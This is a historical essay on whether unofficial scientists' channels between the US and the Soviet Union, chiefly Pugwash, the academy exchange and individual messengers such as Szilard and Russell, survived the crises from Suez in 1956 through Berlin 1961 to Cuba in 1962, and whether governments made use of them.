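# Whether scientist-to-scientist channels survive great-power crises

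## Scientists' channels and what counts as surviving a crisis

Scientists' channels are lines of communication, outside ordinary diplomacy, between researchers in rival states. The best known date from the Cold War, when scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries met at private conferences, visited one another's laboratories and occasionally carried messages between leaders. Newer ones include the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings of senior Western and Chinese scientists that began in 2023.

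People who run such channels often claim that they stay open when official relations break down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped found the most famous of them, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), he wrote that the informal link between US and Soviet scientists survived even when the Vietnam and Afghanistan crises interrupted official relations. He may well be right, but it is much harder to establish whether any government took notice of what the scientists told each other.

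### Tracks and back channels

Diplomats classify talks between adversaries by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments, and Track II talks are unofficial talks between private experts who have some access to their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join private experts in a private capacity. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) uses similar definitions, and its staff add that the unofficial tracks work best when they have some connection to formal policy-making.

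The American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced the term "track two" in a 1981 article. The practice is older, as Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) points out; Pugwash had been running for 24 years by 1981. In a later essay, *Track Two Diplomacy*, Montville repeated his warning that such talks are "in no way a substitute" for official relations. He saw them as a way to look for possible solutions privately, without the pressure of formal bargaining.

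A back channel is a confidential route for messages between governments outside their normal diplomacy, through either officials or private persons. Scholars differ over how official it has to be. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, reserves the term for secret negotiations that the governments have sanctioned. Pruitt (2008) includes any secret communication between the leaderships of opposing groups that aims at a settlement. USIP uses "back channel" loosely for Track 1.5 and Track II as a whole, which obscures whether anyone involved speaks or listens on a government's behalf. A seminar of private experts is not a back channel if nobody there does, but a lone scientist is one while taking a single question from a prime minister to a president.

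### A conference, an exchange and a messenger

Scientists have mostly worked through a standing conference, an exchange run by their academies, or a private message carried by one person.

Pugwash, the standing conference, grew out of alarm about the hydrogen bomb. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific exploded with far more force than its planners expected and showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a warning to governments and the public, Albert Einstein signed it shortly before his death, and Russell read it to the press in London on 9 July 1955. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which had eleven signatories, called on scientists to meet and discuss how to avert the danger. After a plan to meet in New Delhi fell through, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and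 China, met in July 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting.

The organisers invited people as individuals, not as representatives of governments or other bodies. The participants aimed to influence governments, keep scientists in touch with one another and educate the public (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). They left the running of the conferences to a Continuing Committee of five: Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States and Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. The committee grew to nine in 1958, with three members from each country. It met two or three times a year, usually in London, and chose the venues, topics and guests.

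The purpose of the meetings remained in dispute. At the committee's first session, in December 1957, Rabinowitch wanted meetings where scientists would clarify their own thinking about the social effects of science. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project, wanted even smaller meetings on immediate political problems, aimed at governments. Rotblat recalled that the committee argued for two days and then decided to hold both kinds.

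The academy exchange had more official origins. In January 1958 the American and Soviet governments signed an agreement on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the agreement included, at Soviet request, a provision for the two countries' academies of sciences to work out their own programme. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, notes that the governments specified the visits closely, naming the institutions that would run them, their length, from two weeks to a year, and even the cities.

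The US National Academy of Sciences (NAS) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed their own agreement on 9 July 1959. Each agreed to send about 20 prominent scientists to the other country during 1959–60 to lecture, hold seminars and see research in progress. At least half of them had to be academy members. Other scientists would go for shorter study visits or research stays of up to a year. The sending academy paid salaries and the fare to the main destination, while the host provided lodging, medical care and travel connected with the visit. The attached lists of subjects included radio astronomy, the biochemistry of cancer and the control of influenza, but not nuclear weapons. The agreement lasted two years, and the academies kept renewing it. By the mid-1970s, exchanges had reached 167 person-months a year in each direction.

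A private message needs none of these arrangements. In October 1960 Szilard wrote to Vice President Richard Nixon, who was running for president, and asked to see him after the election about a recent conversation with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Office of the Vice President (1960) replied on 1 November that Nixon would want to see him. The reply went to a New York hospital, where Szilard was staying, and a week later Nixon lost the election. A one-person channel is quick and discreet, but it depends on that person's health and standing, and on whether the official he contacts stays in office.

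### What governments got, and what they controlled

Governments had reasons to tolerate these contacts and at times to welcome them. One reason was deniability. Wanis-St. John notes that back channels let governments explore concessions that contradict their declared policy. If a professor suggests an idea and the other side leaks it, his government can disown him. Scientists also had technical knowledge that officials lacked, such as how fallout behaves or how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. And people spoke more freely in private than official delegates do when reading out prepared positions. Szilard (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, an account he drafted a month after the first Pugwash meeting, emphasized the informal discussions, where a man might answer "with a frown or a smile without having to say anything".

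Governments were involved in all of the channels, however. The historian Doel (2025), in *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication*, writes that before the exchange began, an American scientist could meet a Soviet colleague only if the American's university, the State Department, the colleague's employer and the Soviet authorities all agreed. The exchange simplified the procedure but left the vetoes in place. Both governments controlled visas, the US government supplied much of the American academy's money, and Soviet institutes belonged to the state. Soviet scientists also needed permission to leave their country. In 1959 American officials approved cold-climate research as a subject for exchange, but it would have brought visitors close to Soviet missile and radar sites in the Arctic, and the two sides never agreed on it.

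Pugwash had more freedom, though less than its founders liked to think. Rotblat insisted that participants represented only themselves, but Kraft and colleagues summarise archival work showing that Chinese and Czechoslovak officials vetted their countries' participants for political reliability, instructed them and questioned them on their return. Funding raised similar problems. The Continuing Committee broke with Eaton because the American public had come to see him as pro-Soviet. In the 1960s, the host country's academy usually paid for the annual conference.

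Rotblat recalls that the Soviet government tried to use Pugwash in 1960 by asking it to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, put the request to the committee, and Rotblat argued successfully against it. By his account, Topchiev later thanked him privately, because Pugwash would have been useless to everyone if it looked like a Soviet front.

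Ties to government can help a channel as well as compromise it. A scientist whose government briefs him before a meeting and questions him afterwards speaks less freely, but someone in authority will hear what he learned. Russell, Rotblat and Powell were about as independent as participants could be, and British officials regarded them with suspicion.

### Four tests of survival

"Survival" can therefore mean several things, and a channel may manage one without the others. Four tests keep them apart:

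- Contact: the scientists still meet or correspond.
- Access: scientists on both sides can still reach their own decision-makers.
- Use: a government sends, receives or tries out something through the channel.
- Effect: what passed through the channel changed what a government did.

Contact is the easiest to check, since conferences publish lists of participants and academies count visits. Access is harder to check because it depends on whom a scientist could telephone in their own country. A channel can lose contact and keep access, as when advisers on both sides still see their ministers but can no longer get visas to see each other. If use leaves any traces, they are in government files. Effect calls for a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, because a government that adopts a scientist's proposal may have been about to do the same thing anyway.

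The academy exchange in the early 1980s shows that scientists can stay in contact without having a working route to decision-makers. In February 1980 the NAS suspended joint symposia and workshops with the Soviet academy in protest at the internal exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. It left individual visits to each scientist's conscience, and those visits continued. Yet by 1985 the NAS's governing council had concluded that its lines to the Soviet academy had "atrophied", so that it could not realistically hope for Soviet colleagues to intervene in human rights cases. The visits gave the Americans no working route to Soviet decision-makers on human rights, and the National Research Council records no case in which they carried a government message or changed a decision. These findings apply only to the visits. The NAS had exempted from its suspension separate, closed arms control talks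 between its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) and a Soviet counterpart.

### Days and years

The kind of crisis matters as much as the kind of channel. An acute crisis lasts days or weeks. Leaders make decisions by the hour, and the danger is that one side misreads the other. A long freeze lasts years, during which official talks are suspended or lack substance and hostility becomes routine.

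Most scientists' channels are too slow for an acute crisis. Under the 1959 agreement, an academy had to give at least three months' notice of the subjects its study and research visitors wished to pursue. The Continuing Committee met a few times a year. Unless a conference is in session, such bodies can contribute only personal acquaintance during a week of emergency. A scientist on one side knows whom to call on the other, and each can reach someone in power before the decision is made. Contact over the previous ten years may help a great deal at that point, or it may not help at all.

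Speed matters little in a long freeze, when the threat is attrition. Sponsors lose interest, visas stop coming, and senior people retire without successors. Agreements also expire. The academies' agreements ran for two years, so both sides had to sign again during any long freeze, and the academies could not insulate their programme from relations between the governments. *Soviet‐American exchanges* (1964), in Physics Today, reported that the academies renewed the programme in May 1964 in an annex to the general agreement on cultural exchanges. The governments took seven weeks to negotiate that year's general agreement, according to the history *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, and it cut the academic programmes substantially. The channel survived by the test of contact, but on a smaller scale.

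A freeze, unlike an emergency, gives scientists time to work through a technical problem over several meetings, take the result home and try to persuade a ministry. Any effect they have will probably come through an idea that officials adopt later, so it will be hard to trace.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Much of the evidence about these channels comes from the people who ran them. Rotblat was secretary general of Pugwash until 1973 and also wrote its early histories. Participants know things that no archive holds, such as the conversation with Topchiev. But they have reason to remember the times when they mattered, and they seldom saw what their governments did with their reports.

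Their accounts are often hard to check because, as Kraft and colleagues note, many of the relevant papers on nuclear policy remain classified. They add that the informality of Pugwash also makes its achievements difficult to assess. As of 2018, they knew of only one in-depth study that placed the Soviet Pugwash group in international politics, Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*. They write that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly.

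Another bias, which archives can't correct, is that well-documented channels are likely to be the more successful ones. A message that changed a president's mind may appear in a memoir or a declassified memorandum. A message that an assistant threw away probably left no record, and a group that stopped meeting after two years has no anniversary volume. This bias makes a success rate based on well-documented channels too high. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because governments had good reason to keep quiet about the contacts they found most useful, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

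Public signs of esteem are much weaker evidence of influence than a government paper from the time that records a scientist's message and what officials decided to do about it, though such papers are much rarer. In the 1960s greetings from heads of state became part of the opening ceremony at the annual Pugwash conference, and in 1995 Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize. But a head of state can send greetings to a conference without intending to take its advice.

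## From Suez to the Berlin crisis, 1956–1961

The first conference that scientists planned in response to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto never took place. Russell and his colleagues meant to hold it in New Delhi in the winter of 1956–57, around the time of the Indian Science Congress. Cecil Powell had sounded out senior Indian scientists and the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, and they were enthusiastic. But in the autumn of 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal, and travel to India became so uncertain that the organisers abandoned the plan.

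The plan was fragile because the group had little money and no organisation. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) recounts how it had already turned down two rich sponsors. Within days of the manifesto, Cyrus Eaton had offered to pay for a conference if it met at his lodge in Pugwash, and the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis had made a similar offer for Monte Carlo. Russell's circle hoped for a sponsor who set no conditions. When the Suez crisis came, they had no second venue, and the Continuing Committee did not yet exist.

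Russell wrote to Eaton again in November 1956. This time he and Rotblat accepted the lodge, but insisted on keeping the conference separate from the other meetings Eaton held there. Eaton flew the participants in from four continents in July 1957. The war had delayed the scientists by about half a year, and its lasting effect was to make them dependent on Eaton.

### The break with Eaton

Eaton paid for all of the first two conferences. For the third, in Austria in September 1958, the organisers raised $24,000 from about a dozen donors towards the Americans' travel, including $10,000 from Eaton. His assistant Betty Royon ran the secretariat, which processed nearly 1,000 pages of material at the second conference. In 1959 the organisers held a meeting at Baden, near Vienna, without his help. Rotblat thought it was less effective than earlier meetings, probably because it lacked proper organisation,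 and that August the organisers went back to Eaton's lodge.

Eaton's politics were the difficulty, because this businessman with interests in steel and railways publicly urged Americans to trust the Soviet Union. In a television interview in May 1958 he said that surveillance in the United States was more extensive than the Gestapo's had been. He visited Khrushchev in Moscow that September and went straight on to the Pugwash conference in Austria. In May 1960 a summit of American, Soviet, British and French leaders in Paris collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and President Eisenhower refused to apologise. Khrushchev then delayed his departure from Paris to chat with Eaton for twenty minutes in front of the press. Weeks later Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize at a ceremony in the village of Pugwash, where Dmitri Skobeltsyn of the Continuing Committee spoke.

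Eugene Rabinowitch had explained to Rotblat in May 1959 why this mattered. Pugwash could mobilise the world's scientists without worrying about its respectability, but it also wanted to provide "indirect communication channels between governments", and for that, he wrote, the trust of the "establishments" was indispensable. He wanted guests such as the geophysicist Edward Bullard, who had led the British delegation in disarmament talks at Geneva, and Amrom Katz of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that did research for the US Air Force. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the leaders sought such people because they made the conferences look politically balanced and might open a way into government. Rabinowitch wanted access to government, and he thought Eaton's publicity was driving away the people who had it.

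In September 1960 a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that the next session of "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The Continuing Committee's three American members, Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited, that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor shaped their content and could attend future ones only as a guest. Their Soviet colleagues were less worried. Alexander Topchiev had argued in June that a good press officer could correct any wrong impressions.

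The letter did not satisfy Pugwash's critics. In May 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a report claiming that communists had exploited the conferences; twelve pages of it were about Eaton. By then, though, scientists close to the new president were attending.

### Moscow, 1960

The organisers postponed the Moscow conference twice. They first planned it for April 1960, but moved it to September because too few Americans with both sympathy for Pugwash and good government connections accepted. By then the presidential campaign was under way, and several Americans withdrew because they feared attacks at home.

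Jerome Wiesner, an electronics specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to London on 10 September to explain this to Topchiev. Wiesner was likely to become John F. Kennedy's science adviser if Kennedy won the election. He told the committee that the Americans had worked for two years to get their government to support Pugwash and that its support now seemed possible. He also thought it wrong to break off the talks in "times of stress". The committee postponed the conference until after the election and agreed on strict rules to keep it out of the press.

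As a result, Pugwash held no conference for fifteen months. Sachse suggests that a meeting in April might have cleared up technical disagreements about verifying a nuclear test ban, and so helped the Paris summit. That seems doubtful, since the summit broke down over a spy plane. The scientists did not meet because the Americans were worried about their reputations, although no government had forbidden the meeting.

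The conference finally opened at the end of November 1960, about three weeks after Kennedy's victory. Wiesner and Walt Rostow, an MIT economist, both attended. Kennedy later made Wiesner his science adviser and Rostow his deputy national security adviser. Sachse writes that the two men established the first contact between the future administration and the Soviet government. She places this before the election, but the conference took place between the election and the inauguration. She does not report what they discussed or whether Kennedy had asked them to raise anything. She also credits this conference and later ones with bringing Wiesner closer to Evgenii Fedorov, who had headed the Soviet experts at Geneva in 1958.

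### Two weeks at Stowe

Since 1958 Khrushchev had threatened to change the status of West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside East Germany through which large numbers of East Germans were leaving. On 13 August 1961 the East German authorities closed the border inside the city and began to build the Wall. On 1 September the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, ending a pause it had observed with the United States and Britain since 1958. The seventh Pugwash conference opened four days later in Stowe, Vermont, and the eighth was held there from 11 to 16 September.

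The Soviet delegation came and stayed for both meetings. *The Seventh International Conference on Science and World Affairs* (1961), a file of documents from the two meetings, lists 47 participants for the first and 49 for the second, including the same eleven from Moscow. The eleven included Topchiev, the physicist Igor Tamm, the military theorist Nikolai Talensky and the interpreter Vladimir Pavlichenko, whom Sachse identifies as a KGB man.

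Oceanographers and biologists attended the first conference. The second, on disarmament and world security, drew more people with government experience. George Kistiakowsky had been Eisenhower's science adviser until that January, and Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi had also advised Washington. Henry Kissinger came from Harvard. William Penney of the Atomic Energy Authority came from Britain, and Solly Zuckerman of the Ministry of Defence attended as an observer, as did Katz, one of the men Rabinowitch had wanted two years earlier. Neither list includes Wiesner, Rostow or anyone from East Germany, Poland or Czechoslovakia, the communist countries with most at stake in a German settlement.

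In a letter written six days after the eighth conference closed, Rotblat described it as particularly embittered and fractious (Kraft 2020, *Confronting the German Problem*). The participants could not agree about the resumption of testing, among other subjects. On 15 September Leo Szilard drafted a statement for the conference to issue. It said that the participants had examined the causes of the deterioration that led to the new tests but had not reached a consensus. It added that opinion on some disarmament questions had often not divided along national lines, and that several subcommittees had agreed on tentative proposals. This was only a draft, but Szilard was writing for people who had attended the same sessions and would have noticed a false account of them.

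The participants also considered setting up an international science centre in Berlin and holding a Pugwash conference there. Both ideas required East Berlin's cooperation. Gerd Burkhardt, a physicist from Hanover and the only West German on the lists, supported them warmly. In his paper he called the Wall the failure of Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's "policy of strength". He also argued that any peace treaty must accept the Oder–Neisse line, the post-war border between East Germany and Poland, a deeply controversial position in West Germany. The science centre was never set up. Burkhardt's colleague Werner Kliefoth made enquiries in Bonn and told Rotblat in November 1962 that the two German governments would have to talk to each other first, which was impossible while Bonn refused to recognise East Germany.

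### Szilard's plan for Berlin

Szilard's conference paper, "On the So-Called Berlin Crisis", was the most elaborate proposal in *The Seventh International Conference on Science and World Affairs*. He began by claiming that the United States and the Soviet Union shared a long-term interest in keeping Europe as stable as possible. He then asked what would make Germany dangerous even if Moscow accepted every reasonable Western proposal.

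Szilard considered what might happen if both German states became sovereign and formed a loose federation, whose governing body could act only with at least half the votes from each side. If the federation merely preserved the division, he wrote, all Germans would come to agree on unification as their goal. An armed uprising in East Germany could then draw in Soviet troops from one side and West German troops from the other, and end in all-out war. If the federation led to a united Germany, Germans might next agree on recovering the land they had lost to Poland, and in a disarmed world neither superpower could protect the Poles. Szilard concluded that no settlement could guarantee stability, but that delaying one would add to the difficulties.

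An appendix set out a package of eleven points. The main ones were:

- Both German states would be sovereign members of the United Nations, free to federate with each other.
- The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France would recognise the Oder–Neisse line.
- East Germany would move its capital to a city such as Leipzig or Dresden. East and West Berlin would become two free cities, neutral like Austria, with free communication between them.
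- Each city could build elevated highways to West Germany and Poland, with East German traffic passing underneath.
- Until the two German states agreed on quotas, up to 3 per cent of each category of emigrant could move between them each year.
- Neither German state, nor Poland or Czechoslovakia, would make or receive atomic weapons. American weapons on the continent would stay under direct American command, and Soviet weapons outside Soviet territory under direct Soviet command.

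Szilard designed the details to address Soviet worries. Quotas for each category would limit the flight of professionals. Once East Germany had moved its capital and certain railway junctions out of East Berlin, it could check people before they entered the city, and the border between the city's two halves could reopen. He believed that Moscow would accept the package if the two sides first agreed on their long-term aims, but he doubted that they could arrive at the package by "horsetrading".

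Szilard's plan was weak because the Germans would have to make most of the concessions, and nobody at Stowe could speak for either German government. It was also lopsided, since East Germany could ask after ten years for a vote in the two Berlins on joining East Germany, but there was no provision for a vote on joining West Germany.

In a second paper, Szilard considered what would happen if war came anyway. He proposed dividing all American and Soviet cities of more than 100,000 people among about ten lists. Each list would contain the same share of both countries' big-city population and a comparable share of their industry. Either government could pledge not to bomb the cities on a list as long as the other spared them too. If an unauthorised attack destroyed one city, only the list containing it would lose protection. Cities within 50 miles of a bomber or rocket base would not count.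 Szilard wanted the lists explained to local commanders in advance, since civilian governments might lose control for a time. He had already drawn up a provisional set.

Papers like these tended to reach governments. Pugwash called its meetings "private but not secret", meaning that it kept the proceedings from the press but made them available to heads of state. Zuckerman worked in a ministry, and the Soviet members of the Continuing Committee, according to Sachse, attended only with their leaders' permission, if not at their request. So accounts of Stowe probably reached officials in London and Moscow, and perhaps in Washington. But Sachse's evidence for Stowe's importance is that presidential advisers went there. She cites no government document showing how anyone used what was said, so it remains unclear whether either superpower's leaders took notice.

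### The German scientists

The crisis changed Pugwash itself, especially in Europe. Until 1962 only Americans, Russians and Britons sat on the Continuing Committee. In the spring of 1959 scientists from smaller countries and West Germany started a European Pugwash Group. Ten to fifteen members met about twice a year, sometimes in the Geneva homes of the two Americans who funded the group, Martin Kaplan and James Wise. The members were all Western Europeans at first, but in 1961 they began to invite colleagues from the Eastern bloc and the non-aligned countries. Kraft argues that alarm over Germany gave scientists from Eastern and Western Europe a common cause within Pugwash, which they used to push European security up the agenda.

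East German scientists were the hardest to bring in. NATO countries did not recognise East German passports, so East Germans travelling to those countries needed a substitute document, issued by the Western allies' travel office in Berlin, that gave their nationality as "presumed German". By late 1962 East Germans had attended only two Pugwash conferences, in Austria in 1958 and in Moscow in 1960.

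The nuclear physicist Heinz Barwich was due to attend at Stowe but did not travel. The Western restrictions may have stopped him, but Kraft cites the historian Paul Maddrell, who believes that Barwich was already supplying intelligence to the CIA and that the East German authorities kept him at home because they suspected him. Barwich defected in 1964, but Kraft leaves the cause of his absence unresolved.

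East Germans failed to get visas for the London conference of 1962 as well, and two of them, the chemist Günther Rienäcker and the physicist Max Steenbeck, wrote angrily to Rotblat and to their West German colleagues. In December Steenbeck was able to travel to Göttingen for the physicist Max Born's eightieth birthday party, where he discussed the problem with Kliefoth. Kliefoth then urged Rotblat to hold conferences in neutral countries.

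The European group brought Steenbeck, Kliefoth and Burkhardt together in Geneva in March 1963, at a meeting of sixteen scientists from twelve countries. Steenbeck and Burkhardt agreed to write a joint paper on the German problem. The participants also asked the Continuing Committee to choose places that raised no "visa difficulties", and it agreed. East Germans could reach most of the conference cities over the next few years, and they formed their own national group that May.

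Kraft describes Kliefoth as using Pugwash, in effect, as a "back channel". This is a loose use of the term, because Kraft could not establish whether Bonn or East Berlin knew of or directed the conversations, or whether they affected either government. The conversations do show that a crisis can create contact as well as threaten it, since German scientists on the two sides talked to each other more after the Wall went up than before.

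### The exchange between the academies

The American and Soviet academies renewed their exchange agreement in 1961, the year the Berlin Wall went up. It was the first of ten renewals up to 1979. Most visits in this early period lasted no more than several weeks. The National Research Council names only one event before the 1990s that partly interrupted the programme, the Soviet treatment of Sakharov, so the Berlin crisis evidently did not halt it. This account comes from the American institution that ran the exchange, and it does not rule out a dip in the number of visitors.

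Governments did use scientific contacts as leverage, but in exchanges separate from the academies' programme, which mainly covered basic research. The Soviet government was most interested in visits connected with technology, while the American government wanted cultural and informational ones. American officials often used the technology visits as "bargaining chips", withholding approval until the Soviet side gave way on culture. They also refused visas to some Soviet scientists over the objections of their prospective hosts, but the National Research Council links this to the academy programme's later move towards technology and dates none of the refusals to the Berlin crisis.

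The academies also monitored Pugwash. Detlev Bronk, president of the NAS, and S. G. Korneev of the Soviet academy attended its first Stowe conference as observers.

### Berlin on the four tests

Contact survived the Berlin crisis. Eleven Soviet citizens spent most of two weeks in Stowe, Vermont, a month after the border closed, and the academies renewed their agreement. But the organisers must have arranged the Stowe meeting well before August, so it shows only that neither government chose to stop it. Contact had been more vulnerable to the Suez war in 1956 and to the American election campaign in 1960.

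Pugwash had better access to governments than in its first years, though this varied by country. The Americans at Stowe included a former presidential science adviser, but the current one did not attend. A serving British defence official did. Access was weakest in West Germany, whose government distrusted Pugwash. Burkhardt was friendly with the future chancellor Helmut Schmidt, but Schmidt was then in the opposition.

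There is no good evidence that either superpower used the scientists' channel during the 1961 Berlin crisis. The closest case is the contact Wiesner and Rostow made in Moscow nine months before the Wall went up, when neither held office. Neither Sachse nor Kraft describes a superpower sending or receiving a message about Berlin through the scientists in the late summer of 1961.

There is also no case that Szilard's paper had an effect. Some of what he proposed did happen: West Germany accepted the Oder–Neisse line in 1970, and both German states joined the United Nations in 1973. But Burkhardt and Schmidt had also called for accepting the line, as had eight prominent West Germans in a memorandum to their parliament in November 1961. West German leaders had heard the argument at home many times by 1970, and there is no sign that any of them got it from Szilard's paper, which was written for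 a conference in Vermont.

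## The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban, 1962–1963

Pugwash held its ninth and tenth conferences in England in August and September 1962, a year after Stowe. Six weeks after the London meeting closed, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The worst of the crisis passed within a week, but the technical negotiations for a nuclear test ban, which had begun in 1958, went on until the following July. Pugwash has claimed some credit for the outcome of both.

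### The 1962 conferences

The Cambridge conference, from 25 to 30 August, was small and dealt with disarmament, while the London one had roughly 200 participants and a wide agenda. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1962) wrote in *Pugwash 1962* that everyone who went to both found Cambridge more pleasant and much more useful. The London participants elected a new Continuing Committee from a wider group of countries and told it to organise only small specialised meetings for the next four or five years.

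Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a think tank near New York, described several private conversations in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963), written for a small circle of American readers. He wanted to convince the Soviet guests that inspectors could look for hidden missiles without giving away targets. If the missiles travel on vehicles, and the inspectors' reports are delayed long enough for a launcher to move much farther than the destructive radius of a warhead, an enemy cannot use the reports to hit it. A launcher averaging 30 kilometres an hour, for example, could be 90 kilometres away after three hours.

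Brennan explained this idea over lunch to Nikolai Talensky, the military theorist who had been at Stowe, with the Harvard economist Wassily Leontief interpreting. Talensky did not seem to grasp the point, though he took the scratch paper with him. Brennan tried again in London with Lev Artsimovich, a physicist who, he had heard, ran Soviet research on fusion power. Artsimovich understood the idea and thought it ingenious but not very important.

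Brennan also raised the danger that a commander might fire a nuclear weapon without orders. Talensky had mentioned a friend, a general in charge of a division, who might do that to save his troops. Brennan suggested fitting the weapons with combination locks and keeping the combinations at a distant headquarters. Artsimovich studied a sketch of the idea for about half a minute and replied that the headquarters would then become an attractive target. Brennan did not tell him whether American weapons had such locks, although Kennedy had ordered them that June for weapons in Europe. Artsimovich put the sketch in his pocket. Brennan was sure that he would take the idea home, but had no way of knowing what became of it there.

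The American government used the London Pugwash meeting to get a speech on arms control to Soviet scientists. An official in the office of the secretary of defense airmailed copies of the recent speech by Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary, and Brennan and Leontief gave them to most of the Soviet participants who read English. One recipient promised to circulate the speech in Moscow and translate it for colleagues such as Alexander Topchiev. The speech was already public, but no one has documented even this much government use of Pugwash during the Berlin crisis.

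### The week of the crisis

In a televised speech on the evening of Monday 22 October, Kennedy announced a naval blockade to stop further missiles from reaching Cuba. Soviet ships were already on their way.

American and Soviet citizens were meeting in Andover, Massachusetts, that week for the third Dartmouth Conference. The editor Norman Cousins had arranged the first at Dartmouth College in 1960, with money from the Ford Foundation. Its American guests included the diplomat George Kennan and Walt Rostow, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *US-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960). The conferences brought together writers, scholars and public figures more than scientists. The participants at Andover decided to continue after Kennedy's speech. Cousins later recalled, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to US-Soviet Understanding*, that their discussions led directly to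 his role as an unofficial go-between for Khrushchev, Pope John XXIII and Kennedy. His mission helped to free a Catholic bishop whom the Soviet authorities had held for years. Cousins did this work mostly after the crisis, so the conference is better evidence that contact survived the crisis than that it helped to end it.

On Tuesday Bertrand Russell sent five telegrams. He told Kennedy that there was "no conceivable justification" for the blockade and asked Khrushchev not to let the Americans provoke him. Khrushchev answered on Wednesday in a long letter, which the Soviet news agency Tass made public. He wrote that the Soviet government would not make reckless decisions and that the two sides should consider a summit.

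Russell was a founder of Pugwash, but he was acting alone. According to Kraft and Sachse, the Continuing Committee considered him troublesome by the early 1960s, and his part in the conferences was shrinking. His correspondence with Khrushchev was also public rather than confidential. It let Khrushchev make a public statement through a famous correspondent without conceding anything to Kennedy.

Officials in Washington did notice the statement. That Wednesday night Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official and former ambassador to Moscow, telephoned the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger. He said that Khrushchev was desperately signalling for a peaceful way out, and gave as evidence the letter to Russell and reports that Soviet ships were slowing or changing course. In *Russell and the Cuban missile crisis*, Seckel (1984) relies on this call to argue that historians have underrated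 Russell. He also points out that U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, thought Russell's pleas had helped persuade Khrushchev to reply favourably to U Thant's own appeal of 24 October.

Khrushchev's letter to Russell bears the same date, 24 October, as his defiant letter to Kennedy, in which he refused to let Soviet captains obey the American navy. Seckel places the defiant letter a day earlier and describes the letter to Russell as a striking change from it, which weakens his argument. Khrushchev seems to have been threatening Kennedy in private while sounding reasonable in public, so it is less likely that Russell's telegram had changed his mind. McMaster University, which holds Russell's papers, concludes that direct communication between the two leaders was the main reason for the settlement. Russell told a friend that he had not altered history "by one hair's-breadth".

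Kennedy's curt reply reached Russell in Wales on Saturday. Kennedy suggested that Russell turn his attention to the burglars instead of the people who had caught them. Russell later regretted the harshness of his first telegram to Kennedy and admitted that it had probably made little impression.

Leo Szilard took no part in any of this, although he could still reach Khrushchev by letter. He expected a war, left Washington for Geneva with his wife that week and told colleagues at CERN, the European physics laboratory, that he was a refugee. Earlier in October he had written to Khrushchev to propose private talks between Americans and Russians who were close to their governments. Khrushchev agreed, but his reply arrived after the crisis, too late for any talks to help resolve it.

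### The reporter and the KGB man

On Friday 26 October John Scali, a reporter for ABC News, had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the head of the KGB's Washington station. They had been meeting for more than a year. Scali then told the State Department that Feklisov had suggested a settlement in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its bases under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade Cuba. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, took this for the first concrete Soviet offer.

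A letter from Khrushchev arrived later that afternoon. He offered to declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba carried no arms, and asked for an American promise not to invade, but he did not clearly commit to removing the missiles already there. Kennedy's advisers read the letter together with Feklisov's supposed offer and thought the combination looked acceptable. Rusk sent Scali back that evening to tell Feklisov that the highest authority saw "real possibilities" in it.

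For a quarter of a century, most historians assumed that the Kremlin had used Feklisov to test the idea. At a Moscow conference in January 1989, Feklisov said that the proposal had come from Scali, who was also there and vigorously denied it. Fursenko and Naftali (1995) examined Feklisov's cables in *Using KGB Documents* and concluded that neither version was entirely accurate. In the cable about the lunch, it is Scali who is frightened, and he wonders aloud why Castro could not offer to remove the missiles in return for a guarantee. Feklisov did not treat this as an American offer. He also had to explain to his superiors who Scali was, which they would have known if they had already been using him as a channel to Washington.

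The times on the documents show that the meetings did not influence Khrushchev. Feklisov did not report until about midnight on Friday. His cable reached Moscow at 2.20 on Saturday afternoon, almost a day after Khrushchev had sent his first letter, and then sat for four hours in the office of the KGB chairman. By the time the foreign ministry received a copy, Khrushchev had sent Kennedy a second letter with different terms. Feklisov's account of his Saturday meeting with Scali reached the ministry an hour after Khrushchev had publicly accepted a settlement.

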